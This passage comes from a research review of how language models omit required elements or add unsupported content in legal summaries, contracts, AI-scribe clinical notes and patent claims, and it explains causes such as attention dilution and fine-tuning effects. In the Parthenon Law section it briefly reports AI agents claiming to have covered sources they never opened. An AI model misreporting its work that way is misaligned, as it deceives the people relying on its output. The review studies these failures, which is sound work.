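One case shows both errors. The Korean Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to understand it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. A.X-3.1-Light accepted a summary with an invented holding, in which the Supreme Court upheld the lower court and made capacity depend on a fixed IQ threshold. But this model answered yes to every benchmark item, so its answer can't be used to judge how convincing the invented holding was.

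Qwen3.5-9B's mistake on the same case is more informative, because that model rejected nearly half of all statements. It accepted a summary that correctly reported the contract as void but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's rebuttal, and the point that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. A lawyer who read only this summary would not know the reasons needed to apply the decision to another case.

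Invented case citations are a different problem because they are errors about the outside world, not about a source the model was given. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports more than 2,293 logged incidents of such citations.

### Contracts

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four lightweight models write about 8,900 contract clauses of 22 types, using prompts written to test for 34 kinds of failure. A panel of three models scored each clause on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void or to cause litigation). The clause's final score was the worst of the nine.

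About 59% of the clauses scored 3 or 4, meaning they were ambiguous, risky or possibly unenforceable. Only seven scored 5. The share scoring 4 or 5 ranged from 12.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Many of the printed examples are omissions. One clause limits a provider's liability to the fees paid but has no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. A clause by Qwen 3.5 Flash reads "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" and specifies no governing law, court or arbitration procedure.

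The 59% covers vague wording and one-sided terms as well as omissions, so it is not an omission rate, and a single flaw sets the score for a whole clause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was one of the four drafters and one of the three judges. The models had no source document, so the study can't show which terms a client's instructions would have supported.

Tests of contract reading give clearer counts. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) used 510 commercial contracts in which experts had already marked clauses of 41 types. Four models went through the contracts three times, and for each type they either extracted the clause or reported it absent.

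| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses reported as absent | Estimated errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 13 invented, 1 missed |
| qwen3-32b | 13.4% | 10.8% | 9 invented, 3 missed |
| gpt-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 8 invented, 4 missed |
| llama-3.3-70b | 7.7% | 18.0% | 5 invented, 6 missed |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures, which imply that about 32% of the clauses asked about were present. Three of the four models therefore invented clauses more often than they missed them, but they had about twice as many chances to invent a clause as to miss one. Some of the "invented" clauses may also be real passages that a model assigned to the wrong type.

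Models often found the right clause but got its content wrong. Another model, gemini-2.5-flash, compared the extracted clauses with the experts' versions under a strict rubric and marked 51% to 57% of them as wrong. The rate was at least 65% for obligations and numbers but at most 35% for dates and deadlines. Obligations often depend on exceptions. For example, if a supplier must compensate a buyer "except as provided in Section 4.2", leaving out those words changes who pays.

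Yadav and Gurugubelli measure the direction of these errors by subtracting the percentage that drop a condition from the percentage that add one. Two models had nearly the same overall error rate, about 52%, but one dropped conditions more often than it added them, and the other added them more often. The measure leaves out most of the errors because the judge labelled 62% to 71% of them as differences in scope.

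In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of 19 models on 102 contracts from the same dataset. The models had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". GPT-4.1 wrongly gave that answer for 7.1% of the clauses that were present, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1.1%, and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B for 30.6%. Gemma 3 4B never made this error but was among the least accurate models overall, probably because it quoted something for nearly every question.

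If a model misses a clause while reading, it will leave that clause out of a summary or revised draft. These tests don't measure what else the model would omit or invent while writing.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note that the clinician then signs. Researchers can check these notes against the recording, and several teams have done so in detail.

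Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4 write three notes from each of 14 transcripts of simulated consultations, using a one-line instruction. They checked the 42 notes against a list of key elements drawn up by clinical experts. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors and additions 10.5%. Only 53% of the elements were correct in all three versions of a note, and nearly 30% were correct in just one or two. The model could include a fact in one note and omit it from the next, even with the same transcript and instruction.

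In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five digital scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The team reused the earlier study's consultations and checklist, so the two results are not independent evidence about what a note should contain.

Anderson and colleagues also report the omission rate defined at the start, the share of required elements left out. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.7% for the four commercial scribes and was 34.1% for the free one. Two of the five scribes omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor had ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and named no drug.

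In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripts of real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes and marked 127 errors in the 44 resulting notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Additions made up 4% and 11%, respectively.

Omissions aren't always the most common error. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* reports 18 errors in five AI-written notes for handing patients over from the operating room to intensive care, and the most common type was wrong content.

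*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found a different mix of errors. It put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one known kind of failure and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Several searches could find the same error, so these findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

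Wrong content made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. Two scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another scribe left out a diagnosis of gastroenteritis but kept the advice based on it.

In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two scribes recorded the splint as applied. A check that only looked for matching words would find "splint" in the transcript and miss the error.

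The 31.3% figure is probably too low. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be errors. Either the review that rejected them was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

### Why the counts differ

| Documents | Study | Who or what set the required content | Result |
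|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | *TriBench-Ko* | A legal annotator and three attorneys | Models notice additions far better than omissions |
| Contracts, reading | Yadav and Gurugubelli | Expert labels for 41 clause types | More inventions than misses in three of four models |
| Contracts, drafting | Narayanan and Singh | General legal expectations, applied by models | No separate count |
| Clinical notes | Kernberg and colleagues; Anderson and colleagues | Expert checklist | Omissions 86.3% and 76.3% of errors |
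| Clinical notes | Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the scripts | Omissions 83% and 54% of errors |
| Clinical notes | Fox and colleagues | Model reviewers told to reject doubtful errors | Omissions 23.1% of findings |

The number of errors found depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 of their candidate errors back to the stricter of the two reviewing models, this time telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the full panel to 96.5%.

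Strictness had much less effect on the share of omissions, which went from 22.3% to 28.2%. Even if the reviewers had accepted every candidate, omissions would have made up 31% of the errors, far below the 54% to 86.3% in the human audits. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in review could produce a spread as large as the one between those audits. In their test, however, the omission share varied by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 32 points between the audits.

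How researchers search for errors probably matters more. Only one of the eleven targeted searches in the 2026 study looked for omissions. A rater using a checklist counts every missing item as an error, but counts an addition only if they notice it. The products matter too, since the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested with the same procedure differed by 29 points.

Studies also define required content differently. Like human-written patent claims, clinicians' own notes are an imperfect standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, mainly tests whether LLM judges can detect omissions, but it also uses models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with their transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and more than half of the discrepancies in the larger of the two collections were missing facts. A standard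 based on past practice could inherit these gaps. *OmitEHR* (2026), for example, treats as required whatever clinicians have tended to include in summaries.

An incomplete source can cause omissions or unsupported additions. The scribes in the 2026 study had no patient records and often invented missing names, sexes and dates. Excluding errors of these kinds, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and there the missing information led to omissions instead. Adding video to the audio removed almost all of them. With video, the scribe made 10 omissions and 36 errors of wrong content in 2,160 data points. Many of the omissions with audio alone were probably not the model's failures, because details such as a drug's strength may have been visible on the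 packaging but never spoken. The pole-vault claim drafted from an abstract also had omissions because its source was incomplete.

Results agree better when researchers use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot study they cite, physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18%. The scribes' omission rates of 13% to 34% also overlap with the rough estimates for patent descriptions written by AutoSpec and GPT-4o, but the patent estimates come from attorneys' grades, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

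## Why do models leave out required elements?

Claim 1 of European patent EP3060168B1 covers a package for an artificial eye lens. The lens must stay moist without lying in water, so the package is an airtight container with a water reservoir. The reservoir consists of blind holes (holes that don't go all the way through) in the walls of a tray. In *When Reasoning Hurts Legal Drafting* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026), GPT-4o drafted claims from this patent's description and left the blind holes out of claim 1. A model can lose them by missing the passages that describe them, by failing to recognize that they belong in the independent claim, or by dropping them when it makes or follows a plan.

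### Finding the element in the source

Language models retrieve content from their input through a mechanism called attention. Before the model writes a token, it computes a score s for how well each earlier token matches what it needs at that moment. It then converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The model combines the content of all the tokens in proportion to these weights, and repeats the process in many layers. Because the weights add up to one, irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones. If one token scores 7 points higher than each of the others, it gets 69% of the weight in an input of 500 tokens, but only 10% in an input of 10,000.

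In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution in a small model they had trained to pick the one document that answers a question. With 500 documents in the input, the right one accounted for 91% of the output of an important attention layer. With 10,000 documents, it accounted for 1%, and the model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was not specially trained for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

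The largest of these inputs ran to about a million tokens, and many of the wrong documents closely resembled the right one. Both models still succeeded about 95% of the time on the smallest input, which was about 45,000 tokens, and a patent description is much shorter, at 5,000 to 11,000 tokens. Dilution therefore probably explains few omissions from patent claims, but it matters more when a lawyer gives a model thousands of pages of contracts.

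The position of a fact in the input matters less than it used to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5, from 2022, could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle. They tested newer models by placing one useful document at five different positions among 19 others. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The gap was larger in some other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

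*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the architecture itself favors the beginning and end of an input. In its measurements, the middle's disadvantage grew over the first 100 steps of training. The results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that the rest of training removes most of this disadvantage, at least when the model needs only one document.

Collecting facts from many places is much harder for models than finding them in one. Drafting claims requires it, since the elements of one claim may be spread over a summary, several embodiments and an example. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested open models on questions about artificial leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Some questions, such as what the monthly rent was in one lease, needed a single document, while others, such as who all of a landlord's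 tenants were, needed several.

| Model | Documents needed | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | One | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Several | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | One | 85.2% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Several | 95.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | One | 86.6% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Several | 87.5% | 51.9% | 46.9% |

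Length is only one reason for the drop. The shortest input contained 10 leases and the longest 60, so models also had more to collect and add up in the longer inputs, and some of the errors may be arithmetic. *LongBench Pro* (2026) found a similar contrast on other tasks, with models averaging above 80 on basic retrieval but 57.7 on combining scattered information.

A model that finds a fact may not use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on problems embedded in long inputs. The models could repeat the problem accurately in at least 91.8% of cases, but they solved fewer problems as the input grew.

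The same gap appears in legal work by stronger models. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran AI agents on 1,251 legal matters from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. A typical matter had seven source documents and 57 grading criteria. GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the criteria but satisfied all of them in only 3.8% of matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% and completed 11.8%. (If GPT-5.5's failures had been random, it would have completed a matter with 57 criteria about three times in a million, so they must cluster in the harder matters.)

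Missing facts were the largest named category of failure. The agents opened many files but left facts from them out of the finished document, and they sometimes claimed to have covered sources they had never opened. When Geng and Liu added legal checklists and mandatory checks to the same GPT-5.5 agent, failures due to missing facts fell from 4.7% of all criteria to 2.7%. The model could evidently find many of these facts when it was required to look for them.

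### Deciding which details are essential

A description seldom marks which details are essential. Words such as "preferably" and "may" identify some optional features, but long passages describe different versions of the invention without ranking them. Judging by GPT-4o's drafts, the lens patent's description presents blind holes as one of several ways to hold or spread water, alongside a towel, a pouch and an absorbent polymer. A model cannot tell from such a list that the holes will end up in claim 1.

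The omitted elements may have become essential only during examination. The granted claim introduces them after the words "characterized in that", which in European practice usually come before the features that distinguish an invention from earlier products. A drafter who saw only the description might reasonably have left them for a dependent claim, as with the coplanar crossbar of the pole-vault rack.

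Habits learned from summaries probably make models worse at selecting what to include. Models see huge numbers of summaries in training, and a summary replaces particulars with general statements. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with those by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, although they found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The human summaries were also shorter, so brevity doesn't explain the models' lower ratings.

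The models also attached fewer modifiers to each noun. That may do little harm in a news summary, but in a claim the modifiers often state the required elements. If "a water reservoir provided by blind holes in the bottom and side walls" becomes "a water reservoir", the sentence still reads well but loses the distinguishing feature. This is an inference from results on summaries, since Liu and colleagues did not test claims.

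Geng and Liu provide some indirect support. They gave an agent running GPT-5.4-mini ready-made summaries of the source documents, and its scores didn't improve. It did worst on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where it relied on the summary instead of returning to the original.

### Dropping requirements that the user states

Models drop requirements even when a short prompt contains only a handful, which should make finding and selecting them easy. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call this intent hallucination, where a response leaves out part of the request or responds to something that was never in it. When they asked GPT-4o for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, it included Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal.

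Their benchmark has 20,068 queries, and they tested models on a random sample of them. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o met every requirement in 49% of factual queries, 38% of requests for stories and 40% of requests for poems. Some of the failures on stories and poems involved word counts and letters, which are hard for models because they process text as tokens. GPT-4o also graded the responses by splitting each request into separate requirements and checking them one at a time. This method produced scores much closer to human scores than a single overall judgment did.

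Hao and colleagues' figures show mixed effects from adding requirements, although they write that performance consistently declines. On history questions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 70% with up to four requirements to 43% with more than four. On technology questions it rose from 42% to 53%, and Llama 3 70B did better with more requirements on both culture and history questions.

In the factual queries, models often wrote that an answer might not fully meet the request, then gave it anyway. They had evidently processed the requirement but didn't apply it. Claim drafting is harder in this respect because a prompt that only asks for claims doesn't list the required elements. However, Hao and colleagues tested only models from 2024, none of which produced separate reasoning before answering.

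### What training rewards

Initial training and ordinary fine-tuning both reduce a quantity called the loss, which scores the model's prediction of each token in an existing text:

loss = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ given x₁) + ln p(x₃ given x₁, x₂) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. No term measures whether the finished claim contains every required element.

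The training loss at each token depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token, not on how much an error would change the claim. Suppose the correct claim covers a pencil with a shaft, a light and a switch. After the light, the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the token that leads on to the switch and 0.3 to ending the claim. The loss at that point is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The loss is the same if the model, when describing the light, gives 0.7 to the correct word "attached" and 0.3 to "fixed". Ending the claim early would omit the switch, while writing "fixed" would hardly change the claim's scope.

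The effect on the average loss is also small. If the claim has 20 tokens and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the switch and 0.95 to each of the other 19 tokens, the average loss is 0.067 per token, compared with 0.051 if the switch also got 0.95. But when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it leaves out the switch 30% of the time instead of 5%.

If a claim in the training data includes a switch, the text continues with the switch even when the model predicted something else. This method, called teacher forcing, gives the model no practice at continuing from its own incomplete claims, which it may have to do when drafting. Researchers call this mismatch between training and drafting exposure bias. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it by also training their model on its own partial answers. With 5,000 documents, its success rate rose from 15.0% to 18.8%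 on one set of questions and from 6.2% to 13.0% on another. The answers were four-digit document codes, so the experiment doesn't show how much exposure bias matters in a set of claims hundreds of tokens long.

Training does not fully explain omissions. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so a model that matched human drafting perfectly would leave out required elements no more often than human drafters do. The training loss discourages omissions, but only as much as it discourages any equally improbable change of wording.

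Developers can also add later training that scores whole answers, and that score could directly penalize a missing element. But the scorer would have to detect the omission. Models did this poorly in the Korean court test, and the benchmark AbsenceBench measures the same weakness.

### Written plans and the missing blind holes

A plan might be expected to prevent omissions, since a model could list the elements first and then work through the list. The July 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues tested this on 693 granted European patents with three prompts:

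- The plain prompt asked for high-quality claims and nothing else.
- The silent-steps prompt told the model to identify and rank the key technical features, organize them by function and dependency, and write them in formal patent language. It also told the model to output only the claims.
- The written-steps prompt gave the same three steps but had the model write out its thinking before the claims.

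Patent attorneys compared 120 randomly sampled outputs with the granted claims and scored their content coverage, logical structure and language from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as an LLM judge, using the same three criteria. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Scored by | Plain | Silent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Experts | 87.5 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 75.9 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
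| Mixtral-8×7B | Experts | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | LLM judge | 73.2 | 73.3 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Experts | 82.0 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 70.2 | 70.7 | 59.1 |

On content coverage alone, the experts gave GPT-4o 88.5 with the plain prompt, 93.0 with silent steps and 90.0 with written steps. The prompts made almost no difference to the experts' scores for the two smaller models.

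Jiang and colleagues also had people check the models' written plans for 80 examples. The plans contained only 53% to 58% of the features in the granted claims, depending on the model, so over 40% were missing before the model wrote any claims. About 30% to 40% of the features in the plans were not in the granted claims.

GPT-4o's plan for the lens package lists six features, including a "water reservoir system" and "distribution enhancers", but doesn't mention blind holes or the tray. Jiang and colleagues call this a verbalization bottleneck. They argue that putting the reasoning into words replaces exact details with general terms and disrupts drafting patterns that the model learned in training. Early mistakes then carry over into the next step. They describe such errors as "irrecoverable by design" because, in their account, the model writes the claims from the plan, not the full description.

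### Does the plan cause the omissions?

The lens drafts contradict the claim that the errors are irrecoverable. The description remains in the model's input while it writes, and GPT-4o evidently used it again after finishing the plan, because the tray and its walls return in claim 2 and the blind holes return in claim 5 as one way to distribute water.

The drafts from the other two prompts also leave the holes out of claim 1. The plain draft mentions them in claim 5, and the silent-steps draft in claims 2 and 5. The silent-steps draft describes the holes most fully, but its claim 1 requires a water-permeable pouch, and every other claim depends on claim 1. A competitor could probably sell the package described in the granted claim, with blind holes and no pouch, without infringing any claim in that draft.

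The scores also leave the explanation in doubt. Experts rated GPT-4o's written-steps drafts 3 points above its plain drafts, while the LLM judge rated them 5.5 points below. Jiang and colleagues say they rely mainly on the experts. By the experts' ratings, written reasoning helped GPT-4o, but less than the silent-steps prompt did. Only one expert graded each example, so the study can't show how closely experts would agree.

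When the model wrote out its steps, the claims it drafted may have been shorter, with room for fewer features. With Llama-3.1-70B, writing out the steps cut BLEU, an overlap score that penalizes short texts, from 27.2 to 11.7, while ROUGE-L fell only from 38.9 to 35.9. Shorter sets of claims could produce that pattern. The plan and the claims also had to fit within the same output limit.

Another test in the study removed one step at a time from GPT-4o's silent-steps prompt. Without feature extraction, the experts' average score rose slightly, from 92.7 to 93.1. Removing either of the other steps lowered it by about a point. The improvement in the drafts therefore doesn't seem to come from the instruction to list the features first. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the test with written steps, where a poor list could do more damage.

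It is also unclear whether GPT-4o did any "silent" reasoning. It has no separate reasoning tokens, so under this prompt the first thing it writes is already part of the claims. The three steps may just work as better instructions. In the 2024 study of American patents, a more detailed prompt similarly brought GPT-4's wording closer to the reference claims.

The prompt might also have caused the vague plans, because its phrase "key technical features" encourages a short list. A prompt for every component, relation and numerical limit might have produced a plan that included the blind holes. A more direct experiment would be to add the holes to GPT-4o's plan by hand and check whether they then appeared in claim 1. Jiang and colleagues relied on expert annotation and case studies instead, and they call their explanation a "testable hypothesis".

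### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models reason at length before giving a final answer. This resembles the written-steps prompt, but developers train these models to reason, and the models can return to the source many times before drafting. GPT-5, which works this way, scored far higher than GPT-4o on scope in the Dis2Pat test. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning alone, but the result doesn't suggest that reasoning ruins a draft.

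A cleaner comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this with five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts with every requirement met by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Although this net change was small, 10% to 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail, some in each direction.

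Reasoning improved results by 5.3 points on requirements that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer, but lowered them by 8.5 points on requirements for exact local form, such as avoiding commas. Much of that loss came from changes in answer length, and among answers of similar length it was about 2 points. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups of requirements after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same split then appeared in all four models of another family, Hunyuan.

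Whether a claim includes every required element depends on the whole claim, so reasoning might reduce missing components while helping less with details such as an exact temperature or volume. This is a guess, because none of the prompts involved patents. Senthil Kumar also found that, for requirements that apply to the whole answer, answers were hardly more likely to be correct when the reasoning discussed the requirement more closely. A model can therefore include an element in its reasoning and still omit it from the claim, which a bottleneck in the plan wouldn't explain.

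Other evidence is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made DeepSeek models less sensitive to a document's position in the input. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) examined 50 failures by hand and found that models that wrote out their reasoning often broke instructions about the output, while those that answered directly were more prone to logical errors. Reasoning models also differ greatly. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 812 instruction violations by o4-mini and 1,061 by DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 did substantially better than both.

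More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Geng and Liu varied the reasoning effort on ten of the hardest legal matters. GPT-5.5 did better at the high setting than at medium, but got worse at the highest setting. On a few matters, accuracy at the highest setting was less than half its level at medium, because the extra reasoning committed the agent more firmly to a wrong approach.

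## Why do models add content that the source does not support?

An inventor's notes rarely contain everything that a finished patent does, so a model that drafts from them can leave gaps or fill them. Several features of training make the model more likely to fill them. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing the training data, but mostly with small models that answered factual questions from memory. There is less evidence about drafting from a source, and most of it is indirect.

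### Elements that usually occur together

A model trained on many patents learns which elements tend to appear together in claims. If the source doesn't mention one of them, the model may add it anyway.

Suppose an inventor's notes describe a lighted pencil with a shaft and a light but don't explain how the light turns on. The light might come on when the pencil tilts, so the notes don't imply a switch. Suppose also that the training patents include 100 handheld lights, of which 90 have a description that mentions a switch, and 60 of those 90 also have a claim that recites one. The remaining 10 lights have no switch in the description or the claims.

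- A model that always noticed whether the description mentioned a switch would never add one to the pencil claim.
- A model that ignored the description would add one 60% of the time, which is the overall rate in its training data.
- A model that noticed the missing switch in four drafts out of five would add one 12% of the time (0.2 × 60%).

Even the 12% error rate adds up in a long document. If the notes lacked five such elements and the errors were independent, 47% of drafts would contain at least one invented element (1 − 0.88⁵).

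Models probably overlook missing elements easily because attention works on the tokens that are present. If an invention has no switch and the notes don't mention one, they contain no tokens that mark its absence. The training loss also does little to discourage models from adding the usual element, because most patents in the training data do include it.

Some of the errors described earlier fit this explanation. Two AI scribes included physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations, presumably because so many clinical notes include one. A model extending a claim for an e-cigarette case added "a secondary storage compartment", a plausible part of a carrying case. These examples can't establish the cause, though. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on patents that differ only in how often a switch accompanies a light, then count the unsupported switches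 each copy adds. For now, the explanation is a fairly safe inference from how models learn.

### Training examples that contain more than their source

The idea that training pairs can teach a model to add content that its source doesn't contain is older than today's language models. It comes from research on summarization and on data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a table of facts into sentences. The training examples paired a source with a human-written text, and the writer often knew things the source didn't contain.

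For example, a table might give a footballer's name, club and date of birth, while the human-written biography also gives a nationality. The loss is computed over the whole biography, including the nationality. Since the table doesn't contain it, the model can reduce its loss only by giving more probability to plausible nationalities, and it isn't rewarded for leaving the nationality out.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) lists mismatched training data as a proposed cause of hallucination. It also cites Parikh, who considers hallucination inevitable even without the mismatch and suspects that duplicated text makes it worse.

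Patents have a large mismatch of this kind. *PAP2PAT* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2024) matched 1,813 patents with research papers about the same inventions, because inventors often give their attorney a draft paper instead of separate notes. The patents averaged about 18,000 tokens and the papers 8,000. An automatic entailment check measured how well the papers supported sentences sampled from the patents. The papers scored 44.8, and the patents scored 88.6 when checked against themselves, so the papers supported roughly half of what the checker could recognize as supported. Some of that support came from generic content, since a different patent on a similar subject scored 29.4.

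The rest of the patent's content came from outside the paper. An attorney can interview the inventor, study the drawings and think up variants, but the training pair contains only the paper and the finished patent. The model is therefore trained on the added detail without the work that produced it. The imbalance between source and patent is even greater in Dis2Pat.

Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on the paper–patent pairs lowered its factuality, but it also changed the style and length of the model's output, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch. A better test is to remove training examples that are unfaithful to their source documents. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by its co-author David Thulke and others that did this with models that answer from retrieved documents, and it made the model more faithful to its sources.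 That is the closest thing to a direct test of this cause, although the task was not patent drafting.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Fine-tuning can also require a model to state facts it didn't learn in its initial training. Several researchers suspected that this would teach it to assert things without basis.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the original controlled experiment on Google's PaLM 2-S. They used factual questions, such as where a place is located, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

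The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when test accuracy was highest, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes they did a lot. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy. Once the model has learned the unknown half as well, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

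Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer open models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. When the training set had no new facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

They then tested whether the model was learning a general habit of answering without knowledge. They taught it which countries made-up places were in, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. Both sets forced the model to assert facts it had no basis for, so a general habit can't explain the difference. At 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily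 from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the made-up names became more like real ones.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference in a shared memory:

effect on an old fact = learning rate × push toward the new answer × overlap between the two names

The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

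This experiment measured forgetting, but a model can also make claims about things it never knew. In those cases, a habit of answering seems to matter more. Becker and colleagues split the human-written answers in a training set into single claims and checked which ones Qwen3 4B could already recall. They then trained versions of the model on the same prompts, varying the share of known claims in the answers. Each version's 2,079 training examples included 302 refusals. They tested the versions with questions about 500 varied subjects and requests for biographies of 500 people.

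| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims, varied subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Becker and colleagues write that accuracy improves as the share of known claims rises, but their figures show no improvement between 0% and 50%. Accuracy improves only when all the claims are known. The model then refuses far more often, although its training data contained no more refusals. It also writes fewer correct claims, 2,679 in the biographies compared with 4,268 at the 50% setting, so the method reduces unsupported additions but increases omissions.

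All of these models answered from memory, so the results may not carry over to drafting from notes. Every granted patent has to contain something new, which could make patents an especially bad case. But when a model learns from pairs of notes and patents, most of the new facts should be in the notes, where it can learn to copy them. It has to supply a fact itself only where the patent goes beyond the notes, so this cause probably does most of its harm when training pairs are mismatched.

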